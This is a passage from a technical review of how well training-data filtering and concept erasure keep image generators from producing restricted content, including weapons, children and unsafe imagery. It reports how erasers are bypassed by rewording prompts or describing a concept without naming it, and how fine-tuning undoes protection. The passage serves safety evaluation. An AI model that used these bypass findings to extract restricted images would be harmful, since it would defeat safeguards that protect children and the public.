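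At 869 classes, both of the newer methods erase much less thoroughly than in their own tests. One reason may be that text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have only 768 dimensions. If the 131 kept class names point in independent directions and SPEED must preserve all of them, at most $768 - 131 = 637$ directions remain for redirecting 869 classes, and in general no matrix can redirect them all exactly. UCE has 1,000 conditions to fit in the same 768 dimensions and finds a least-squares compromise. This count is rough, since class names aren't independent and SPEED prunes and extends its list of concepts to preserve. But any method that solves for a single matrix will run into a similar limit.

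*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead edits the prompt's vectors during generation. It finds words whose removal would move the prompt further from a set of forbidden directions, then removes those directions from the words' vectors. It also weakens related features in the partly generated image. With 869 class names, the forbidden directions could fill most of the 768 dimensions, which would leave little of the prompt. Because the weights are still the full model's, anyone who has downloaded them can switch the protection off, so the 0.28 is a result for a filter around the full model and is not evidence about erasure.

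### What the filtered model loses

The filtered U-Net draws the requested breed 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model, but its pictures are worse in other ways. Its FID on the dog classes is 10.72, compared with 7.92 for the full model. VQAScore, a vision-language model's rating of how well a picture matches the whole caption, falls from 0.68 to 0.48. Since the breed is usually right, the drop probably comes from the rest of the caption, such as the setting, light and camera angle.

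Rajan and colleagues checked whether a larger network would make up for the missing data. They enlarged the filtered MMJiT model from 260 to 416 million parameters, and its FID stayed about the same (8.23 before, 8.46 after).

Filtering harms the kept classes more when they have little in common. A second experiment kept 150 randomly chosen classes, from electric guitars to hermit crabs, and withheld 850. The filtered MMJiT model drew the kept classes correctly 25% of the time, against 57% for the full model, and its FID was 19.09 against 8.67. The U-Net's accuracy fell from 71% to 55%. A model filtered this way is a strange ideal for erasure, because it suppresses the withheld classes but also draws the permitted ones poorly.

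UCE's edit did more damage than withholding the data. On the dog classes, UCE's VQAScore of 0.31 is worse than the filtered model's, and its FID of 12.43 is 1.71 points worse than the filtered model's and 4.51 points worse than the full model's. Using the filtered model as the standard for everything would understate the damage, because only the smaller FID gap would be reported.

As with GLIDE, no model was trained on an equally small random sample, so the experiments can't separate the effect of removing certain objects from the effect of removing 87% of the images. The loss of quality also depends on how much the filter removes. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found no measurable loss from filtering when unsafe images made up at most 9.6% of the data.

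One experiment gives a better idea of what knowledge filtering removes. Rajan and colleagues chose ten materials, including bronze, moss and ceramic, that are common in withheld photographs and rare in pictures of dogs. They asked the MMJiT models for dogs made of these materials and compared each result with a picture from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, using a similarity score restricted to the object and its material. The full model scored 0.7705 and the filtered one 0.6890. Using another generator's pictures as the reference is a weakness, since a good bronze poodle could differ from the one Qwen-Image drew. But one would expect the filtered model to score lower, because filtering out concepts such as garbage trucks also removed photographs that showed materials like bronze.

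### A branch that can be detached

Rajan and colleagues propose a way to learn about bronze from a photograph that filtering would withhold, while discarding the object it shows. Their Pristine Model trains on all the data, but separate parts of its attention layers handle separate parts of each caption.

A language model first splits each caption into the identity of the main object and a description of everything else, with the identity removed. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand". The text encoder processes the two halves separately, so nothing about rifles can leak into the vectors for the second half.

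Each attention layer that reads the prompt has three sets of weights, which Rajan and colleagues call branches. The shared branch reads the blanked-out description of every picture. The safe branch reads the identity when the object belongs to a kept class, and the unsafe branch reads it when the object belongs to a withheld class. Each branch calculates a change to the emerging image $x$, and the layer adds the two changes:

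$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{mode}},$$

where "mode" is either safe or unsafe. Training uses the ordinary noise-prediction error. A rifle picture therefore updates the shared and unsafe branches, a dog picture updates the shared and safe ones, and both update the rest of the network. Afterwards the developer deletes the unsafe branch. The first half of any later prompt goes to the safe branch, and someone who asks for a garbage truck gets something like a dog.

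Rajan and colleagues illustrate the idea with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In their example, the digits 0 to 4 are safe and appear only in thin strokes, while 5 to 9 are unsafe and appear in both thin and thick strokes. A picture of a thick 9 goes to the unsafe branch as "a digit 9" and to the shared branch as "a thick digit", so the shared branch learns thickness mostly without learning which digit is thick. After the unsafe branch is removed, the model draws thick 0s to 4s, which were not in its training data, and does not draw 5s to 9s. A model trained only on the safe digits would have had no thick strokes to learn from.

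On the dog split, the Pristine U-Net drew withheld classes 0% of the time when prompts named them, against 2% for the filtered U-Net. Its FID was 8.35 against the filtered model's 10.72, closing most of the gap to the full model's 7.92. On MMJiT, Pristine scored 0.7404 for dogs in unusual materials, recovering about 63% of what filtering had lost. Rajan and colleagues also showed that the way captions are split affects what the model retains. In a variant test, moving the material into the removable half of the caption ("a bronze teapot") lowered the materials score from 0.7112 to 0.6814.

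Quality improved because the shared branch and the rest of the network learned from all the photographs. It is more surprising that the Pristine Model also suppresses the withheld classes better than a model trained without them. This is probably because each photograph has a single label. The filtered model trains on whole captions, so it can learn a little about sofas from a caption that mentions a beagle lying on one. In the Pristine Model, the word "sofa" in that caption goes to the shared branch, and the safe branch learns almost nothing but the names of dogs. When a tester asks for a sofa against a plain background, the word goes to the safe branch, which has never handled it.

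If this explanation is right, the test also has a gap. The language model that splits the captions blanks out only the main object and may name anything else in the scene. A garbage truck in the background of a park-bench photograph would reach the shared branch by name, and that branch stays in the finished model. The prompt "a beagle next to a garbage truck" might therefore produce a garbage truck even if "a garbage truck" does not. The published prompts name only one object at a time, so they don't test for this.

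Prompts that describe a withheld class without naming it may show the same problem. On the U-Net, the Pristine Model drew withheld classes from such prompts 2.82% of the time, about the same as the filtered model's 2.80%. On MMJiT the rate was 6.2%, even though prompts that named the class never produced it. The shared branch had trained on photographs of withheld objects paired with descriptions of their appearance. In one of Rajan and colleagues' examples, an iguana becomes an "object" with a scaly head, a spiky crest and a large cheek scale, so a prompt listing those features uses what the shared branch learned.

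### CC12M, with more than one thing in the picture

Web images rarely centre on one object, so for CC12M Rajan and colleagues chose 11 restricted categories. Six relate to safety or intellectual property: children, firearms, bladed weapons, fictional characters, famous artworks and landmarks. The other five (dogs, dinosaurs, mythical creatures, jackets and denim) are harmless and test whether the method works on arbitrary concepts. A vision-language model tagged about 38% of the images with at least one category, and the filtered model trained on the rest.

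A simpler Pristine Model has two branches. For a restricted picture, numbered placeholders replace the restricted objects in the caption before the caption reaches the shared branch, and the unsafe branch learns what the placeholders stand for. Ordinary pictures go through the shared branch alone. With this design, captions don't have to be split when someone uses the model, but any request for a restricted concept also goes straight to the shared branch.

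The safety test uses 500 prompts per category, 5,500 in all, each asking for a specific example such as a katana or a golden retriever. A second, larger vision-language model lists the categories it finds in each image, and the image generator fails a prompt if the prompt's category is on the list. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well the image generators follow permitted prompts.

| Model | Restricted category drawn (%) | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
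|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.42 | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Filtered | 5.87 | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.29 | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The Pristine Model no longer suppresses restricted categories better than the filtered model; it draws them more than twice as often. By my calculation, it closes 85% of the gap. It recovers 61% of the quality lost on DPG-Bench but only 29% on PRISM-Bench. The two-branch design may contribute to the leakage, although on ImageNet it performed nearly as well as three branches, with withheld classes appearing in 1.06% of pictures. The messier dataset seems at least as likely a cause, because the tagger will have missed some restricted objects, which then reach the shared branch under their own names.

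The filtered model, trained on none of the tagged pictures, still scores 5.87%, or about 323 pictures out of 5,500. The Pristine Model scores 13.29%, and only the difference, about 7.4 percentage points, is good evidence that it kept something the filtered model never had. Without the filtered model for comparison, a reader would probably attribute the whole 13.29% to leakage from the restricted data.

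The 5.87% itself is harder to account for, because Rajan and colleagues give only the average over the categories. If a single category supplied all 323 pictures, the model would be drawing it for 65% of the requests, and the average would look the same. Each of the usual sources of a floor could contribute here:

- **Missed labels.** Jackets and jeans appear in a huge number of photographs of people, often at the edge of the frame. If the tagger overlooked 1% of the restricted pictures, about 46,000 would remain in the filtered data.
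- **Near neighbours.** The judge looks for the broad category, so a model asked for a katana fails the test if it draws any bladed weapon. A filtered model that has seen kitchen knives, adults and lizards may get close enough to a sword, a toddler or a dinosaur.
- **Mistakes by the judge.** Blue trousers can pass for denim, and a cardigan for a jacket. Counting how often the judge finds each category in pictures drawn for unrelated prompts would give an estimate of this error.

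Jackets and denim seem the most likely source. Named characters such as Batman seem the least likely, since both the labels and the judge should be more reliable for characters, though a filtered model could still put together a caped figure in a mask.

The judge also undercounts, because it is instructed to reject any subject that looks malformed or poorly drawn. Even the full model, trained on all 11 categories, passes only 56.42% of the time. A filtered model that produces a crude but recognisable pistol may therefore score zero. The 5.87% is a rate of convincing pictures, which is more useful to a developer worried about misuse than to a researcher who wants to know what the model can assemble.

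### After the plain prompts

Rajan and colleagues tested only plain prompts. They did not search for adversarial prompts or embeddings, run inversion or completion probes, or fine-tune any model on the withheld classes. UCE's close match with the filtered model is therefore weak evidence of erasure, given how badly UCE did under Lu and colleagues' embedding search. Rajan and colleagues ran the four suppression methods on the dog split, which is an extreme case, and did not try them on CC12M.

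In language models, a method similar to the detachable branch has held up under fine-tuning. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to a network during pretraining, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the main network. Deleting the module then removes most of the ability. They used about half a million tokens of text on the removed subject to fine-tune models with the module deleted, filtered models, and full models that had undergone unlearning after training. The models with deleted modules resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones and substantially better than the unlearned ones.

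Their work also shows that a filtered model can predict withheld data well when the kept data resemble them. They withheld stories about deadlines from a collection of children's stories sorted by topic. The filtered model predicted the deadline stories as well as the full model had after about 65% of its training. Deadline stories use the same words and plots as the others, much as images of sofas share fabric and shadows with images of other furniture.

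Rajan and colleagues tried a similar design on images by adding a removable module outside the attention layers, without splitting the captions. Their model drew withheld classes 1% of the time, compared with 0% for the Pristine Model on the same network, and drew the classes that were kept 85% of the time, compared with 91%. They conclude that splitting the captions isolates the unsafe knowledge better, but the difference in suppression is small, and neither model has been tested after fine-tuning.

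I expect the Pristine Model to relearn withheld classes faster than a filtered model would. Every withheld photograph updated its shared branch and the rest of its network, without a limit like the one Roland and colleagues place on how often the main network learns from sensitive text. The weights that remain after the unsafe branch is removed have already been trained to draw an object with a scaly head, a spiky crest and a cheek scale. A few photographs of iguanas might be enough to link the name to that appearance, whereas a model trained only on dogs would also have to learn what scales look like.

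## Producing a concept whose images were removed: synthetic shapes and the child-filtering study

The filtered CC12M model produced images of restricted categories for about 6% of requests. Nobody knows how many of these resulted from training images that the tagger missed and how many the model composed from permitted ones. Telling the two apart requires a dataset whose contents are fully known, such as drawings of simple shapes. For web images, the most direct evidence comes from a child-safety study that removed pictures of children from the training data and then prompted the model for a child wearing glasses.

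### Circles, triangles and an unseen combination

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on drawings of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight kinds of drawing. The training data contained only large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one property. The models therefore saw triangles, blue shapes and small shapes, but never a small blue triangle.

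The model received three numbers, each 0 or 1, for shape, colour and size instead of a caption, so the experiment needed no text encoder. In a text-to-image model, a failed combination may come from an encoder that blurs two words together, but here it could only come from the image model. A simple classifier trained for each property estimated the probability that an image had the requested value, and the image's score was the product of the three probabilities. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on each property and 0.125 overall.

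The model first learned the four training kinds, then the unseen combinations that differ from some training kind in one property, and finally the small blue triangle, which differs from every training kind in at least two. By the fourth pass through the data it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it coloured nearly everything red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. The small blue triangle appeared quite suddenly, around the fortieth pass.

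Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. A drawing counts only if every property is right, so the property that the model learns last, here colour, holds back the whole combination. In their toy version, the model has a probability $p$ of learning each ability at any training step and never forgets one. After $t$ steps it has learned all of $k$ abilities with probability

$$P = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^k .$$

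With $p = 0.05$, the chance that all the abilities have developed reaches 90% after 45 steps for one ability, 66 steps for three and 89 steps for ten. The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities. This is discouraging for anyone who filters out a combination but leaves its parts in the data, because a combination of many parts takes only somewhat longer to appear than one of few, and developers generally train until pictures look good. The toy model assumes that abilities develop independently, which real ones probably don't.

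Models sometimes fail to recombine what they have seen. In another version of the experiment, one of the three input numbers was 1 only for small triangles. The model then drew small triangles whenever that number was 1, even when the request as a whole was for a circle, and further training on the missing kinds of drawing didn't fix the problem. Okawa and colleagues show something similar in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but not pandas. Asked for a coloured panda, it changed the background or the lighting, probably because it had never seen pandas in different colours. Parts are easy to recombine when they vary separately in the training data, as glasses do because people of all kinds wear them.

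They repeated the experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The order of learning was mostly the same, although one unseen combination appeared before the combinations in the training data. They attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the data. They warn against applying the results directly to large generators and present them as hypotheses to test on those models.

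### How rare a part has to be

A filter rarely removes every image, so it matters how many examples a model needs before it can use a concept in new combinations. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training images of one kind from 0 to 300. The model learned to change a shape's colour after about ten examples. It learned to change the shape itself only after the number of examples passed a threshold, and it needed more examples to generate unseen combinations than to generate the kinds in its training data.

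They conclude that if a model can't learn a concept below some critical frequency, safety filtering only has to push the concept below that frequency and doesn't have to be perfect. This would matter because they consider perfect filtering of a large dataset practically impossible.

The thresholds in the shape experiment were low, however. Ten images in a training set of about 5,000 is 0.2%. The child-filtering study used two collections of captioned web images: CC3M, with 2.3 million images, and LAION-Face, with 34 million, each showing a human face. Based on Creţu and colleagues' estimates, their filter reduced the share of images showing a child from about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M, and from about 12% to 2% in LAION-Face. Both shares are still above 0.2%, though the comparison is loose because children vary far more than the colour blue does, and a model may need many more examples to learn them.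 Still, it would have been surprising if a filter that left this many images of children had completely removed the model's ability to generate them.

### Why the proposal is to remove children

Sexual images of children are illegal, and developers must keep them out of training data, but Creţu and colleagues explain why that is not enough. A generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two, just as the shape model combined triangles with blue. Child-safety and non-profit groups, including Thorn and All Tech Is Human, therefore recommend removing images of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content.

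Removing either images of children or sexually explicit images would follow the same logic. Creţu and colleagues chose children because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer rule than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to filter well. A developer could also remove all people, as OpenAI did for GLIDE, but few users want a general image generator that cannot draw people.

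Researchers can't test this on the real target for legal and ethical reasons, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses stand in for the sexual content because they also change how a person looks and can make it harder to tell whether that person is a child. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and a matched model on the filtered version, then prompted both for a child wearing glasses.

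The best detector in the child-filtering study caught about 94% of child images, so the filtered models had still seen some children. The study therefore tests filtering as developers could carry it out today. It is a less clean test of composition than the shapes experiment, where the held-out combination was absent from the training data.

### Counting queries

To measure difficulty, Creţu and colleagues count how many pictures a person would have to request before getting the wanted one. Let $r$ be the chance that a single request succeeds. As with the nude pictures from Stable Diffusion, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent requests is $1-(1-r)^n$. The number of queries is the smallest $n$ that brings this chance up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

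$$Q_\alpha = \min\{\,n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.95 and write $Q$ for the result. If half of all requests succeed, four requests give a 93.75% chance of at least one success and five give 96.9%, so $Q = 5$. If a quarter succeed, $Q = 11$. For a small success rate $r$, $Q$ is close to $3/r$, so halving the rate roughly doubles the number of requests needed. A success rate of 1% gives $Q = 299$.

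Creţu and colleagues count a defence as good enough if the time needed for $Q$ requests exceeds some very long limit, such as 20 years. If making and checking a picture takes ten seconds, 20 years is enough for about 63 million pictures, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million. To be 95% confident that $Q$ is at least some number, a tester has to make that many pictures without a success, which in this example means about 63 million. They therefore consider the measure good for showing that a defence has failed, but are unsure that it could ever show that one is sufficient.

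People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3, and any rating of 1 or more counted as a success. With the filtered models, $Q$ was between 7 and 12, depending on the dataset and how the requests were made, which implies that between about 22% and 39% of requests succeeded.

For the same kind of request, filtering lowered the raters' confidence by more than two points compared with the unfiltered models, on a scale six points wide. But a success rate of one in four is still very high for someone who can ask again. According to the study's summary, getting around the filtering takes "only a few more queries".

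Filtering gave less protection on the larger dataset. With the same kind of request, $Q$ was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be weaker still for commercial models trained on billions of images. However, a larger share of LAION-Face's remaining images showed children, and with only two datasets, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of the images the filter missed.

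Fine-tuning undid most or all of the protection, and it also taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a harmless cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained.

Prompting alone never produced that character, whether with its name or with any of 20 written descriptions, even though the model had learned a lot about cartoon animals. This fits the shape experiments. A small blue triangle is fully specified by three properties the model has already learned, whereas a particular character depends on many exact choices of proportion, marking and colour that no short description includes. Filtering should therefore work better against a character or an individual face than against a broad category that is similar to things in the training data.

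### The children became older

Raters also estimated the age of the youngest person in each successful picture. The average was 7.6 years with the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 with the filtered one. For LAION-Face, it rose from 7.4 to 15.4. After accounting for differences in style and quality, Creţu and colleagues estimate that filtering made the people in these pictures look between six and eight years older.

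There are two likely reasons. The filter may have missed teenagers more often than small children, since a 16-year-old is easy to mistake for an adult, so the children left in the training images would be mostly older. Or the model may have started from the adults in its training images and made them look younger, but not as young as small children. Only the second would be composition in the sense of the shape experiment. Checking the ages of the children in a sample of the remaining images would help to decide between the two.

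The shift also affects how to read $Q$. Anyone under 18 counts as a child, so a picture of someone who looks 15 is a success, though another rater might see an 18-year-old adult. If the rule had been "under 12", the filtered models' success rate would have been lower and $Q$ higher. As with Mickey Mouse in CommonCanvas, the wording of the rule changes how well the filter seems to work. The raters did not always agree even on whether a picture showed a child. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a defence should aim to make a model useless to offenders, since nobody can define exactly what it must not produce.

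The researchers acknowledge that their stand-in, a child wearing glasses, is simpler than real abuse images and involves only faces and clothed people. If the real combination is harder for a model to produce, their figures overstate the danger, but nobody can lawfully test this. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers would normally check prompts and generated images too.

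### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removed whatever else was in them. Creţu and colleagues asked each model 50 times for a playground, a mother and a woman. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble generating playgrounds than the unfiltered one, but the filtered CC3M model did not. Their explanation is that LAION-Face includes only pictures with a face in them, and the face in a playground usually belongs to a child, so the filter removed most playgrounds. More than half of the images in CC3M show no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained after filtering.

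Filtering also had less predictable effects. It made mothers easier to generate, perhaps because the model no longer had to separate the mother from the child beside her, but raters judged the mothers to be older. Images of women and mothers from the filtered LAION-Face model more often looked like paintings or other artwork than like photographs.

The filter's many false positives could have caused these losses. To check, Creţu and colleagues trained two more models with detectors that wrongly flagged far fewer pictures and caught slightly fewer children. On LAION-Face, the new filter no longer made mothers look older or women look more like artworks. But on CC3M, it reduced the number of playgrounds and made mothers more stylised, which the original filter had not done. They conclude that both filters have unintended effects, and it is hard to see a pattern that would let a developer predict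 them.

Standard quality scores barely reflect these effects. A measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, calculated over four sets of captions, changed significantly after filtering in only two cases. An erasure method judged only by its similarity to the filtered LAION-Face model would be penalized for preserving the ability to generate playgrounds.

### Erasing a combination directly

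A model can combine concepts it learned separately, so filtering the training data to prevent a combination means removing one of the concepts entirely. An erasure method can target only the combination. Kumari and colleagues trained a model to respond to requests for "kids with guns" as it responds to requests for kids, while ordinary training on pictures of kids and pictures of guns preserved its ability to generate each.

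Kumari and colleagues used CLIP to score how well the pictures drawn for "kids with guns" matched each word. The score for "kids" barely moved, from 0.63 to 0.62. The score for "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, which shows that the guns had mostly gone from these pictures. For "kids" and "guns" separately, they show sample pictures that resemble the original model's but give no scores, so any loss in the model's ability to draw a gun by itself remains unmeasured.

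A model trained on many pictures of kids and many of guns, but none of kids with guns, would probably still draw the combination. If so, erasure suppresses the concept better than filtering does, and similarity to the filtered model would be the wrong goal. But erasure's advantage depends on how the prompt is worded. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that after they removed Van Gogh's style, the model could still paint *Starry Night* when given the title, and that someone has to find and remove each such case separately. It is also an open question whether a request for an armed toddler would get past an edit that targets "kids with guns".

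In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how often rewording a prompt evades an eraser. They grouped 79 everyday objects under 11 broad categories, such as vehicles and food, and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They applied six erasers, including UCE, RECE, MACE and ESD, to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures per prompt. After erasing a category by name, they prompted for objects in it and used CLIP to check whether the pictures still belonged to the category.

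| Erased category | Unedited model (%) | Range across six erasers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| Electronic | 86.0 | 78.6–81.2 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on cars and bicycles, and in most of the 11 categories about 80% or more of the pictures still showed a member of the category. Erasure worked better when the prompt contained the erased word, as in "red car" after "car" was erased. Across all objects, the share of such pictures that showed the target fell from about 93% to between 23% and 34%. Erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing all 63 at once, which sometimes left the object in place.

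These failures follow from what erasure and filtering each treat as a concept. Most erasure methods start from a word or phrase and change what the model draws for it, so an edit aimed at "vehicle" may not affect "car". A filter removes pictures, so if its rule for vehicles covers cars, the model is never trained on pictures of cars, whatever their captions call them. Rajan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their filtered model drew withheld objects about as rarely when the prompt only described them as when it named them. Saha and colleagues did not train a filtered model, but it seems fairly clear that one would have failed less often than the erased models.

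Their finding on attributes is different. They prompted for two objects and gave the erased one an attribute, for instance a wooden bench and a bird. Erasers often moved the attribute to the other object, producing a wooden bird. As measured with CLIP, this happened in 35% of the unedited model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure. They classify it as a side effect of erasing. But a model that had never seen a bench would also have only the bird to attach "wooden" to. Some of the increase may therefore come from lacking the concept, whether through an edit or through filtering.

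Erasers also damaged concepts that they should have kept. On prompts outside the erased set, the share of correct pictures dropped from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. Losses were greatest for concepts close to the target. Erasing a blue couch, for example, could stop a model from drawing a blue chair, because the two have similar names or representations. Filtering children out of the training data made the LAION-Face model worse at drawing playgrounds for a different reason, which is that children and playgrounds appear in the same pictures. The damage from erasing a concept is therefore a poor predictor of the damage from filtering it, and vice versa.

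### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. They attribute the gap between the two to what they call latent information, the patterns a model learns across many training items. A developer can delete an item from a training set, but no single item contains such a pattern.

The problem is worse for generators than for the classifiers on which researchers first developed unlearning. A classifier that forgets a photograph of a cat may label it a dog, but it still chooses from the same fixed list of labels. A generator's possible outputs are practically unlimited, and people value it because it can produce things that were not in its training data. The ability to generalise that lets it draw a purple lizard also lets it draw a concept whose images were filtered out.

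Users can also supply the missing information. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. If a user enters that person's address and demographic details, the model may infer something sensitive about the person's health. The outcome the person wanted to prevent then happens even though no trace of the records is left in the weights. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* similarly used passages in the prompt.

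Conversely, suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it, which matters if a law requires deletion. A company that has to delete an artist's pictures does not do so by making the model refuse the artist's name. Suppression may even require some part of the system to keep the knowledge, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise him, even if the generator has not learned him. Bogen and colleagues think that removing illegal images from the training data may be necessary but is not sufficient.

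Copyright makes it hard to define what to suppress. In the United States, a picture can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected one, which courts judge case by case and no program can calculate. A method that stops a model from producing images similar to one drawing of Mickey Mouse may therefore still allow images similar to another.

One reply is that developers don't need guarantees, since no security measure comes with one. Bogen and colleagues grant that removing data may make similar outputs less likely. In Rajan and colleagues' experiments, filtering cut the success rate for withheld ImageNet classes from 67% to 2%. But the filtered models in the child study still succeeded at least a fifth of the time. The size of the benefit depends on the concept and on how complete the filter is, so the claim that filtering suppresses a concept has to be tested for each one. Bogen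 and colleagues' argument is a reason to run those tests, but it does not show that the results will be bad.

If a model can rebuild a child from adults, a developer could also filter more widely and remove adults too. That worked against prompting in GLIDE's case, but each wider filter removes more of the model's intended uses, and Bogen and colleagues list such unintended losses as a problem in their own right. The playground results show that these losses begin well before a filter removes all people.

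The threshold that Okawa and colleagues found is the most promising reply, because it would allow a developer to succeed with an imperfect filter. Creţu and colleagues also think that better automatic detection might one day remove enough images to make direct misuse impossible. They suggest finding out which pictures of children matter most to the model, so that detectors can concentrate on those. It is not yet clear whether such a threshold depends on the number of remaining images or on their share of the dataset. If it depends on the number, a detector that misses 6% will fail on any large enough collection, because the number of missed images grows with the collection. If it depends on the share, the same detector might work at every size, provided that the concept was rare to begin with. To test this, researchers would need to remove a concept completely from a reliably labelled dataset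 and then put it back a few images at a time, as Okawa and colleagues did with blue circles.

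## Unsafe images from models trained only on safe images

Friedrich and colleagues, who found no loss of quality from light filtering, trained the same generator on seven data mixtures that differed in the number and proportion of unsafe images. The proportion mattered more, which is some evidence, for one broad concept, that a filter should be judged by how much it reduces the share of unwanted images rather than their number. The most useful result for judging erasure comes from the mixture with no images labelled unsafe. The model trained on it still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time when prompted mostly with requests meant to provoke them.

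### One model, seven mixtures

The generator, PRX, is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. Its 7.94 million training images are synthetic, mostly from the FLUX and Midjourney generators. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided computing resources for the study.

LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, labelled the images by comparing each one with a written policy and rating it safe or unsafe. The policy has nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the training images, or 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues removed these images to train the filtered model and repeated them to make the more contaminated mixtures. They trained every model for 100,000 steps with the same settings, so the filtered model is a matched reference.

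Each model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard was the main classifier used to judge the images, and three other classifiers checked its results. LlavaGuard had also filtered the training data, so the filtered model generated images that the same classifier would have removed from that data. A mismatch between the filtering and judging criteria therefore can't explain the floor.

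| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share (%) | Outputs judged unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6 | 26.2 |

Training with the same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 20.6% when the dataset had 7.94 million images and 26.2% when it had one million. When unsafe images were kept at 1.2% of the dataset, cutting its size from 7.94 million to one million made no significant difference. The smallest dataset gave a higher rate, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

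Every model saw 25.6 million images in training, counting repeats, so each unsafe image came up about 26 times in the million-image dataset and about three times in the eight-million-image one. To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of repetition, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model for twice as long on a mixture with 0.6% unsafe images. Its rate stayed within half a point of 18.4%, even though it saw each unsafe image twice as often. Doubling the share to 1.2% without the extra training added 1.6 points. This is a single run, but it suggests that a detector with a fixed miss rate would work about as well on eight million images as on one million.

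The results give less support to the hope that a filter only has to push a concept below some threshold. Friedrich and colleagues fitted this curve to the seven mixtures, with the unsafe share $p$ and the output rate $q$ both in per cent:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}} .$$

A threshold would need a large exponent, which makes the curve stay flat at first and then climb steeply. With an exponent near 1, the curve climbs almost from the start and reaches half its total rise when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowers the rate of unsafe outputs by less than a percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowers the rate by four points. There could still be a threshold below 0.6%, because none of the mixtures has an unsafe share between zero and 0.6%.

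The data contain only 96,000 distinct unsafe images, so the two most contaminated mixtures at full scale repeat them. This may partly explain why the curve flattens at the top. A collection with 800,000 different unsafe images might have produced a higher rate.

Contamination did not affect the rate of unsafe images on harmless prompts, which was between 0.5% and 1.5% for all seven models. Friedrich and colleagues regard this rate as classifier noise. On the adversarial prompts alone, the rate rose from 18.3% for the filtered model to 29.2% for the most contaminated one. The floor therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

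### Missed images

One explanation of the floor is that the filter missed some unsafe images. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reports that the labeller found 91.4% of the unsafe images in a test set. If it did as well here, it missed about 9,000 images, or 0.1% of the filtered data. According to the fitted curve, these would add about half a percentage point to the rate of unsafe outputs.

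At least two of the other three judges flagged 80,366 of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, which is 1.0% of the filtered data. Friedrich and colleagues say this is far too little to explain the floor, but the comparison isn't decisive, because in their own experiment 1.2% of unsafe images added four points.

Retraining gives better evidence. Researchers trained a new model from scratch on only the 6.69 million images that all four judges called safe, and the rate of unsafe images fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. When both datasets were cut to 769,000 images, the gap was smaller, with a rate of 13.8% under this strict filter and 15.3% under the ordinary one. Unsafe images that the ordinary filter missed may therefore account for a few percentage points. Images that even one judge found suspicious cannot account for the rest, because the strict filter removed them. It doesn't exclude unsafe images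 that all four judges missed.

### Mistakes by the judge

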